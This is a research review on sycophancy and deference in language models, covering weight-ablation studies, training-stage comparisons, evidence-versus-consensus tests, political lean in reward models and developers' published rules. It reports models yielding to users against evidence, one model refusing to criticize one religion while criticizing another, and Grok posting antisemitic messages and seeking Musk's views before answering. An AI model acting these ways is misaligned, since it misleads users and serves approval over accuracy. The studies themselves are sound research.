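Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it was also far less willing to accept a correction from an expert, textbook or tool. This may be partly because Opus 5 held its original answers more firmly. But that difference between models can't explain why system prompts that warned only about deferring to the *user* also made the same model less likely to follow trusted sources.

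The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 sycophantic answers from each and estimated how much less likely those answers would become if they set a given weight, w, to zero:

predicted change in loss = −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so a large positive score marks a weight that supports the sycophantic answer. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights, out of billions, to zero.

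With the 1,000 chosen weights removed, Llama gave in to the user on 37.5% of new questions with the same kinds of prompts, down from 57.4%, and Qwen on 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Both models kept most of their general abilities, but they also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources were right. When a reliable source gave Llama the correct answer to a question it had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.86, compared with 6.14 before the removal. Choosing weights from examples with reliable sources and no user claims picked out about a third of the same 1,000.

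This is good evidence that the two behaviors depend on some of the same weights. In Llama, removing those weights roughly halved the effect of naming an answer but barely changed the effect of casting doubt on one. They may therefore partly support picking whichever option the prompt endorses, which is simpler than weighing testimony. Removing the weights also had no consistent effect on how much the models praised users' work or validated their feelings, so excessive updating may not explain flattery.

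### Deference before preference training

Preference training can't be the original source of deference that a base model already shows. Early evidence on whether base models defer was mixed. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither added nor removed the tendency. A later test of OpenAI's base models found little or no such tendency. Sharma and colleagues tracked a 52-billion-parameter model from the 2022 study during reinforcement learning and found that its feedback became more biased and it deferred more to the user's suggested answer, but its repetition of the user's mistakes showed no clear trend.

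Part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Yao and colleagues distinguish a model's lead, the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one, from the push, the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer can switch to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, which is a lead of 2.1. After further training, it gives them 98% and 0.5%, which is a lead of 5.3. A push of 3 would change the base model's answer but not the further-trained model's, even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

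Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 versions of open models from five families. Every base model already responded more to a professor than to a stranger described as nearly always wrong, and later training rarely reversed such rankings of sources. However, much of the effect did not require trust in the source. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B.

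Backing down in conversation followed a different pattern across training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, and every later version abandoned them more often. Tülu 3 backed down most after instruction tuning and less after preference training, while OLMo 2 backed down more at every stage.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from a right answer to a suggested wrong one 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the chatbot. Three other families showed the same pattern, but the base version of Qwen2.5 switched more often than its chatbot. These are raw counts, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly to begin with had fewer chances to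 switch. They also combine seven kinds of misleading cue, including badly labelled examples that involve no deference to anyone.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the largest study, followed 741 versions of models from 30 families or training routes. Each model received a short moral story with a verdict presented as its own, and then a user disagreed. In most cases, the tendency to give in was present before post-training, which then strengthened or weakened it. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement initially raised the chance of abandoning the verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. That gap rose to 59 points soon after developers added instruction-style data to the last part of pretraining.

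Although the average amount of yielding often changed little, a model's own instruction tuning and preference training shaped which stories the finished model yielded on. Huang and Cai could predict most of that pattern from the version that had just completed preference training, but little of it from the base model.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct before-and-after comparison. It tests whether three open models abandon correct answers under increasingly forceful rebuttals, agree with a user's opinions, and give socially sycophantic advice, such as validating users who are in the wrong.

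| Sycophancy score | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Rebuttals: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Rebuttals: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Advice: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
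| Advice: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Advice: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised four of the nine scores, lowered four and left one unchanged, and the average rose by only 0.3 points. The largest later increase in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, came from training on verifiable rewards, which doesn't use a judge's preferences. The base models' high scores on rebuttals seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the rebuttals here escalated to arguments and citations, while those in Yao and colleagues' work could be a bare objection.

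These results suggest that the preference step didn't cause most of the deference in these three models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences could still have contributed. Much of the instruction data consisted of answers written by leading chatbots that had already been through preference training, so the open models may have learned the preferences of those chatbots' raters by imitation. Ruling this out would require instruction data that no preference-trained model had written.

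## Evidence that contradicts the expected answer

An endorsement shows a model what somebody believes about a question. A model can also receive the data themselves, which sometimes favor an answer that an informed person would not expect. If the data are strong enough, a model that tracks evidence should give the unexpected answer, as in the earlier example of a study that contradicts the experts.

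### A puzzle about reversed records

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, built a puzzle in which one answer fits the reported results best and another fits biology better. Several laboratories have repeated some of one another's experiments. A copying accident may have reversed all the results in a laboratory's records, so that increases appear as decreases. The solver has to work out which laboratories' records it reversed. If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, the accident reversed both sets of records or neither, and if they report opposite directions, it reversed exactly one.

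A miniature version has three laboratories, A, B and C, and the solver knows that A's records are correct. A and B report the same direction in three shared experiments, B and C report the same direction in two, and A and C report opposite directions in one. No answer satisfies all six comparisons, so the best-supported answer is the one that satisfies the most.

| Reversed records | A and B match (3) | B and C match (2) | A and C differ (1) | Total satisfied |
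|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| C only | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B and C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose B and C both report that a virus-like molecule lowered the activity of an immune gene that it normally raises. If the accident reversed C's records, C actually saw an increase. "C only" therefore fits the biology better than "none", although it satisfies one fewer comparison. Changing both reports to an increase removes this biological reason to prefer "C only" without changing the table, because B and C still agree.

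The full puzzle has 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. One answer satisfies 23 of them, the biologically expected answer satisfies 22, and no other satisfies more than 21. Zeevi and colleagues gave models 48 such puzzles, either as bare logical constraints or as 44 short scientific reports. The table shows how often each model chose the best-supported answer, with the rate for the answer that satisfies 22 constraints in brackets.

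| Version of the puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 90% (6%) | 96% (2%) |
| Reports, with biology favoring the alternative | 65% (31%) | 27% (71%) |
| Reports, with biology neutral | 77% (19%) | 79% (2%) |
| Biology favoring the alternative, plus a request to formalize the evidence | 88% (10%) | 44% (56%) |
| The same, plus a sentence explaining the paired experiments | 85% (8%) | 92% (8%) |

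Opus 5 could solve the logical problem but usually gave the expected answer when the same problem was presented as biology. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the expected answer even more often. It solved 92% of the puzzles stated directly and none of those in which biology favored the alternative. For GPT-5.6 Sol, neither removing the biological preference nor explaining the pairing made a statistically significant difference.

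### Prior, misreading or deference

A model that chooses the expected answer could be reasoning soundly from its prior, meaning what it believed before it saw the data. The expected answer agreed with normal biology on 15 to 21 more reports than the best-supported one, or roughly eight to ten more experiments. With eight more experiments, and only a 60% chance that each textbook direction was right, the prior odds would favor the expected answer by 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1. That could easily outweigh one more failed comparison. However, the prompt allowed for only one inconsistent comparison, and the expected answer is right only if two failed. Zeevi and colleagues don't assume that following the constraints is always better science.

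Opus 5 may instead have misread the evidence. The reports aren't labelled to show which ones describe the same experiment, and a model that doesn't notice they are paired can judge a laboratory's records only by comparing them with normal biology, which leads to the expected answer. The added sentence, which said that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment but not which reports belonged together, raised Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 92%. The biology was as surprising as before, so misreading explains the improvement better than a fixed preference for the expected answer does. However, Zeevi and colleagues saw only the models' final answers and can't confirm this explanation.

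Deference to respectable opinion is the least likely explanation here, since hardly anyone would care which fictional laboratory mixed up its records. Models also favor plausible conclusions in logic problems, where social approval has little to do with the answer. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B got 82% of syllogisms right when logic matched intuition and 35% when the two conflicted. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was less than one percentage point. *DERELAB* (2026) found confirmation bias in nearly every test of how models revise their conclusions, but the bias almost vanished when Qwen3 32B used extended reasoning. Weak reasoning therefore probably explains some of the apparent preference for the expected answer.

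Different changes to an experiment would separate the three explanations:

| Change to the experiment | Sound prior | Misreading | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the structure of the evidence explicit, without adding evidence | Little change | Moves toward the data | Little change |
| Add much stronger contrary data, clearly presented | Moves as far as the data justify | Moves toward the data | Moves too little |
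| Make one answer more respectable but no more likely | No change | No change | Moves toward that answer |

The last change is the hardest to make, because approval of an answer is usually also evidence that it is correct. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) notes that psychologists draw the same distinction, between informational influence, in which other people's views serve as evidence, and normative influence, which is pressure to agree. Researchers could invent a field in which an official body endorses answers at random, tell the model that the endorsements are random, and check whether they still affect its answers.

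### Climate evidence and a user who disputes it

Nobody argues for the expected answer in the laboratory puzzle, but in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026), a user disputes the scientific evidence given to the model. The study used 770 claims from two U.S. National Climate Assessments, government reports in which experts rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen open models with up to 32 billion parameters had to give the experts' rating. Some prompts contained only the claim, and others added the supporting evidence, then the research gaps, and finally the experts' explanation of their confidence. The user either stated a wrong rating, questioned the right one or reported that several researchers disagreed with it.

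The table shows accuracy without pressure and when the user cited other researchers.

| Model | Claim only, no pressure | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps | With experts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.9% | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.5% | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8% | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Evidence made Mistral and Qwen somewhat less likely to yield to the user, but Llama and Gemma 3 12B yielded more often when they had more evidence, until they also saw the experts' explanation. Koneru and colleagues suggest that a list of research gaps makes it easier for a model to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favor. The experts' explanation describes their confidence in the same standard terms as the answer options, so the improvement in the last column is less impressive than it looks.

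The experts rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a model that always gave that answer would beat all three accuracy scores in the first column. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, scored 54.2% both with and without pressure from other researchers, probably because it gave almost the same answer every time. The user's messages also ended with a request to "rate it accordingly", so some models may have been following that instruction.

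The study shows that small models can abandon a scientific assessment when a user objects, but it can't distinguish tracking evidence from tracking institutional approval, because the correct answer is an expert panel's rating. A model that deferred to the panel would have scored perfectly.

### Judging experiments by their results

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, scored models against experimental results instead of expert ratings. In their benchmark, EDB-Bio, a model estimates the probability that a hypothesis is true, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model is given up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some barely relevant. The correct answer comes from an experiment the model isn't shown, and half of the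 hypotheses are true.

The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not score significantly better than 0.25, although they ranked a random true hypothesis above a random false one about three-quarters of the time. Their probabilities were generally too low. A model that gave every true hypothesis 30% and every false one 10% would rank the hypotheses perfectly and still score 0.25.

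This underconfidence may partly reflect a sensible prior. Igoe and colleagues balanced the benchmark because the original datasets were lopsided. If most such hypotheses fail in real research, a model should start with a low probability unless told otherwise. Telling the models to start at 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their rankings.

The models also changed their probabilities too much in response to new results. The worst case was Qwen3 30B answering without reasoning. When it raised the odds of a hypothesis tenfold, the outcomes justified an increase of only about 35%. A model that favored accepted opinion over evidence would have changed its probabilities too little. Few people have opinions about hypotheses this obscure, so the result shows that models can weigh evidence badly even when no answer is more socially acceptable than another.

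Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 with proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177, and another version changed its probabilities by nearly the right amount. Before this training, the models' probabilities had therefore been less accurate than the evidence allowed. But comparing the models before and after calibration training doesn't show what preference training had done to them earlier.

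### When expert opinion changes

Cases where experts reversed their opinion offer another test, because the old consensus and the new evidence support different answers. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to recommendations in medical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for a current recommendation.

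GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. The much smaller Qwen3 4B recognized it in 90.8% and fully incorporated it in 58.5%. Few of these failures came from repeating the old advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen's answers kept outdated content, and the more common errors included leaving out an important condition or misstating the strength of a recommendation. An instruction to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% but did not significantly improve full incorporation. Longer recommendations were also harder to incorporate fully, which suggests that the models had trouble with details.

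However, the new recommendation comes from a respected institution, as the old one did, so a model that defers to medical authorities would adopt it as readily as one that weighs the evidence. The two models would differ earlier, when a trial has contradicted standard practice but the guidelines still recommend it.

Such a test could use the dataset from *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), which includes 395 standard medical practices that randomized trials later overturned. When asked to grade the strength of the evidence for various claims, the 22 models in the study gave grades that were no better than chance. The study didn't show them the trials that overturned the practices. A direct test would use a model whose training data ended before a reversal, show it the trial without any institution's verdict, and ask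 whether the practice works.

### Forecasts against the crowd

A model's forecasts can be compared with both prevailing opinion and the truth. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) asked ten models to forecast 150 questions at five points over each market's lifetime. They hid the market prices from the models, then compared both the models' forecasts and the prices with the outcomes.

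No model beat the market overall. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points in 303 forecasts. It won 80.9% of these disagreements when the market was close to 50%, but only 19.8% when the market was nearly certain. A model that moves toward a strong consensus may therefore simply be forecasting well.

*TimeSeek* can't measure how much models defer to market prices, because its models never saw the prices. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models that saw market prices mostly gave probabilities close to them, but somewhat lower ones for outcomes priced as almost certain. To measure the crowd's influence, researchers would have to ask the same questions with the real price, with no price and with a false price, and vary how reliable the market appears to be.

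Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this with company earnings in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*. Thirteen open models read quarterly reports and either forecast earnings directly or adjusted the analysts' average forecast. Adjusting the average put 59.5% of forecasts within the range of analysts' estimates, compared with 41.1% for direct forecasting, but it made the forecasts less accurate. The extra error may have come from bad adjustments rather than from following the consensus. An adjustment of zero would have reproduced the average, which always lies within the range, yet about four in ten adjusted forecasts fell outside it. The prompt also told the models to stay near the average unless they had strong evidence, so the study can't show whether they would have done so on their own.

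### Before and after training

None of these experiments compares a model immediately before and after preference training, but some related studies compare base models with finished chatbots. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three such pairs of models statements that contradicted well-known facts, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B followed a one-sentence falsehood 67.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for the chatbot. When a short passage elaborated on the falsehood, for example by describing Messi's basketball career, the figures were 98.3% and 95.4%. The other two pairs showed a similar pattern.

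*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that base models generally followed contradictory statements at least as often as chatbots did, with Qwen3 8B as an exception. Further training thus seems to make many models less likely to accept bare assertions that contradict their prior knowledge. That helps when the assertion is false, but it could also make them reject a surprising truth. Like the earlier comparisons of base models with chatbots, this one doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

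Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, demonstrate a cleaner design, though with a reward for winning a game instead of a judge's preference. They trained small models from scratch on games in which a key usually opens a chest. In 5% of cases, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A key that fits still fails 20% of the time, so after k failures the probability that the lock has changed is

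0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

This gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% and 56% of the time, almost exactly matching these probabilities. After it, they chose the hammer 10% and 77% of the time. The reward made them more decisive in both directions, even though the key was usually the winning choice.

The result changed when the models had rarely seen anyone switch to the hammer in time. When the switch made up at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it with the standard amount of training, and the models became even less likely to try it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level succeeded. By analogy, rewarding a chatbot for correct answers might not teach it to give a surprising correct answer that it almost never gave before.

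The same design could test preference training directly. Instead of rewarding wins, researchers could train one copy of the model on the choices of judges who prefer the familiar key, and another on the choices of judges who have no such preference. Both copies would start with the same prior and be given the same failures. If only the first became less likely to switch after two failures, the judges' preference for the key would be the cause.

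## Political questions and the rules written for them

People disagree about politics partly because they believe different facts and partly because they want different things. A chatbot that leans toward one party may have learned the preferences of the people who rated its answers, or it may be reporting evidence that happens to support that party's views. Researchers at MIT tried to separate these possibilities by training reward models only to distinguish true statements from false ones.

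### A lean without raters

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) began by testing three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic in a similar style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was stronger in the larger models, though the three also differed in training data and methods.

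Raters' own politics could explain that result, so Fulay and colleagues next trained reward models on pairs of one true and one false statement instead of human preferences. The pairs came from four datasets: TruthfulQA, the science questions in SciQ, a set of Wikipedia facts called FEVER, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods generated by GPT-4 and Gemini. The researchers trained Pythia base models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the lean usually grew with model size.

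The lean also varied by topic. The table, calculated from a regression by Fulay and colleagues, shows how much higher the left-leaning statement scored. The two columns use different reward scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
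| Labor unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The leans in the last column are small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.23 means a 56% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 0.07 means 52%. At an optimization strength of 2, a chatbot that began evenly split on labor unions would give the left-leaning view about 61% of the time. This is a projection, because Fulay and colleagues studied reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

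### Where the lean could come from

Fulay and colleagues checked whether political content in the training data explained the lean. They found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets, and the lean remained when they removed it before training. They also tested whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained the word "not" more often, for example, a reward model might penalize both for that reason. They trained a simple classifier that uses only single words and sequences of two or three words. It reproduced the lean for the AI-generated facts, so style may well explain that case, but its results showed no clear relationship to the lean for the other three datasets.

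A word-counting classifier can miss differences in tone, though. In the clean energy pair, the left-leaning statement is a hopeful prediction and the right-leaning one is a complaint. A language model wrote all the test statements, and it may have written better versions of the views it leans toward.

Another explanation is that the facts favor the left on some topics, so a model that learns to recognize truth will lean left on those. This predicts a strong lean where one party disputes a scientific consensus, such as on climate change. But in the models trained on true and false statements, the lean on climate was only slightly above average. The lean on labor unions was more than three times as large, although science questions don't show whether unions deserve support. Climate did have the largest lean of any topic in the models trained on human preferences, but if learning facts had produced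 that lean, one would expect this pattern in the models trained on true and false statements instead. The comparison isn't quite fair to this explanation, because Fulay and colleagues had removed the climate questions from the training data.

The lean could also come from pretraining. If carefully factual writing comes disproportionately from institutions whose members lean left, a base model may learn to associate factual writing with left-leaning opinions. A reward model built on it and trained to reward factual writing may then reward those opinions too. It would favor respectable opinion even if no rater did. The lean grows with model size, which fits this explanation because larger models learn such associations better. But larger models also learn more facts, so the effect of size doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

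*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reward models take on values from their base models. The study gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. Models built on Meta's Llama gave higher rankings to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher rankings to words about relationships, such as "love". The base models' token probabilities showed the same difference before any instruction tuning or preference training.

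Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma chatbots, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap narrowed during the first third of training on about 77,000 comparisons, then held steady. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to largely remove the gap. Even that many did not close the gap between a third family, Qwen, and the other two.

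In Christian and colleagues' tests, the Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Neither pattern matches the left-right divide that psychologists have found among Americans, in which liberals put most weight on care and fairness while conservatives also stress loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study establishes that identical preference data can produce reward models with different values, so it is risky to attribute a reward model's lean to its raters.

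Fulay and colleagues cite an earlier finding, by Santurkar and colleagues, that base models lean right and shift left after fine-tuning. If that is true of Pythia, the reward models can't have acquired their left lean simply by copying its opinions. They could still have inherited an association between factual writing and left-leaning views that appeared only once training rewarded factual writing. All 12 truth-trained models came from the Pythia family, so repeating the experiment with several other base models would show whether the lean depends on the base.

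### Whose opinions do reward models match?

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven public reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. The models agreed best with people from the South with less formal education. People with low incomes also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views ranked low. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across models. If preference training made models track the opinions of educated professionals or respected institutions, the reward models should have agreed best with highly educated people.

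Two of the seven were also among the three in which Fulay and colleagues had found a left-leaning bias. Elle's measure may explain much of the apparent conflict. Elle turned each model's scores for the possible answers to a question into percentages, then measured how far these were from the percentages of people in each group who chose each answer. Suppose a question has four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a reward model with no opinion gives each of them 25%. On Elle's scale, where 1 is a perfect match, this model scores 0.93 against a divided group that splits 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. It scores only 0.65 against a group that splits 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and would score the same if that group's views were reversed. A reward model without strong opinions will therefore look most like the most divided groups and least like committed partisans of either side.

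The result is still evidence against the idea that preference training simply gives models the views of an educated elite. The evidence is weak, though, because the reward models date from 2024 or earlier and the measure doesn't show which side a model takes when it takes one.

### When no evidence settles the question

Most of the political statements in these studies mix facts with values. Economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces teenage employment, but that is a factual question. People who agree on all the figures can still disagree about whether higher pay for many workers is worth the loss of some jobs, because the answer depends on their values.

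Tracking social acceptability is a fault on factual questions because the model should follow the evidence. Evidence can't settle a value question, so a lean in either direction doesn't show that the model has ignored any. On the death penalty, for example, a reward model that gives a high score to the claim that executions deter murder may be wrong about criminology, but giving a high score to the claim that murderers deserve to die isn't that kind of mistake.

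A developer needs some other standard for such questions. A chatbot could reproduce the spread of public opinion, but that would make approval the target, and its answers would change with the country and the year. It could withhold its own view and describe who holds which view and why. This replaces the value question with a factual one, which the chatbot can get right or wrong, though it still has to choose which views to mention and in what order. Or it could treat opposing sides alike, doing for each whatever it would do for the other.

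### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, turned the last idea into a test and a training method. They paired 50 topics from opposite sides of American politics, such as socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique when asked to criticize Christianity. When asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make what it called a blanket attack and criticized particular doctrines, laws and movements instead.

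An AI judge compared the two answers in each pair for rhetorical bias, using a list of 38 techniques such as adding caveats for one side only. Another judge rated each answer for helpfulness. Both scores are needed because a model can look balanced by hedging everything, which is no help, or be helpful by arguing enthusiastically for whatever the user asks, which can be slanted each time.

For training, Phan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. Gemini then rated where a new answer fell between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and answers near the midpoint of 3 received the highest reward. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness reward, so an evasive answer received little or no reward even if it was balanced. On a separate set of prompts, they rewarded only helpfulness. Training on about 1,000 prompts in total was enough to change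 Qwen3 14B substantially. The last column of the table shows results on an Anthropic benchmark that tests whether a model helps with matching requests from both sides.

| Model | Rhetorical balance | Helpfulness | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B before this training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B after this training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
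| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Phan and colleagues graded these results with GPT-5.5 rather than the judge used in training, and the ranking of models held with other judges. Training also affected more than rhetoric. When forced to choose between lives, the original model valued those of every non-white racial group well below those of white people. After training, the values were much closer to equal.

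Despite its full name, "Helpfulness Consistency", the helpfulness score averages the ratings of single answers without comparing the two sides. A model that half-helped everybody would score about the same as one that fully helped the left and refused the right. The even-handedness benchmark does compare the two sides, so the rise from 82% to 98% is the more convincing result.

This experiment compares the same model before and after training on a judge's verdicts, so it shows that what a judge rewards can change a model's political answers with little data. It doesn't show that ordinary raters caused the original slant. Phan and colleagues cite a study of 18 models by Potter and colleagues in which a lean toward Biden over Trump was stronger after instruction tuning and RLHF, but that comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

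A balanced answer can also be inaccurate. Suppose one party says a policing program cut burglaries by 10%, the other says it did nothing, and good studies support the 10%. An answer halfway between them would be wrong. Phan and colleagues say that their method targets only the contested gap between the two sides and leaves consensus positions alone. A developer who uses it must therefore first decide which claims count as consensus, and could base that decision on either the evidence or respectable opinion. Phan and colleagues also acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not be where most people would agree, and suggest that developers could aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly. That target is defensible for questions of value, but using it for factual questions would amount to training for acceptability.

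### Claude's constitution

Several developers now publish rules for how their models should handle political questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed rules on conflicts between evidence and authority. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and expects to keep revising it. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to create synthetic training data.

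The constitution comes close to defining evidence tracking for factual claims. Askell and colleagues want Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with "the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They also want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They consider it a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and call this "epistemic cowardice".

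The rules written for Claude call for balance and reticence on political topics. Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, should use neutral terms, and should make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. Businesses that build products on Claude may change some of these defaults.

The two sets of instructions are mostly compatible, because one concerns facts and the other opinions. Suppose a health agency recommends a screening program and a large, well-run trial then finds that it saves no lives. Claude should say that the program probably doesn't work as intended, and can let the user decide whether the government should keep funding it.

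They are harder to reconcile where the constitution itself relies on agreement. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. A model could follow that instruction by checking what official bodies say, and so defer to them, which the calibration rule was meant to prevent. Askell and colleagues also want people across the political spectrum to see Claude, "rightly", as fair and trustworthy. The word "rightly" excludes a reputation for fairness gained by slanting the facts, but in training, a rater's approval shows only that the answer seemed fair. If the evidence favors one party on some question, an accurate answer may seem unfair to half the raters.

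In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues openly use a form of social acceptability as a standard for ethical questions. Where full neutrality is impossible or undesirable, they aim for "value judgments that wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". This is consistent with their rule on calibration as long as Claude can tell ethical questions from factual ones, which is difficult when a single sentence contains both.

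They also distinguish sincere assertions from performances, such as a persuasive essay a user requested. Most tests of political balance ask for performances. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still be badly wrong about what gun laws do, so a high score for even-handedness is little indication that its stated beliefs follow the evidence.

### OpenAI, xAI and the US government

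OpenAI sets out its neutrality goals in its *Model Spec*, under the heading "Seek the truth together". Under the 2025 version, the model should give most attention to the best-supported views while still representing others that have significant support. This is a sensible rule for factual disputes, though "support" can mean either evidence or supporters. OpenAI also published an evaluation of political bias in 2025. Phan and colleagues point out that this evaluation scores single answers for five kinds of bias but doesn't compare how helpful the model is to opposing sides.

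Elon Musk's company xAI presents Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to chatbots that are too careful to avoid giving offense. Its record shows that being willing to offend is not the same as following evidence. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company apologized and blamed a change that included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. If a model rejects respectable opinion because it is respectable, its answers still depend on social approval rather than evidence.

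That same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a contested question. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had looked for what the company or Musk might have said to align with them. This is an unusually clear case of a model tracking what is acceptable to its developer, an audience that studies of sycophancy don't test. xAI responded with a written rule telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

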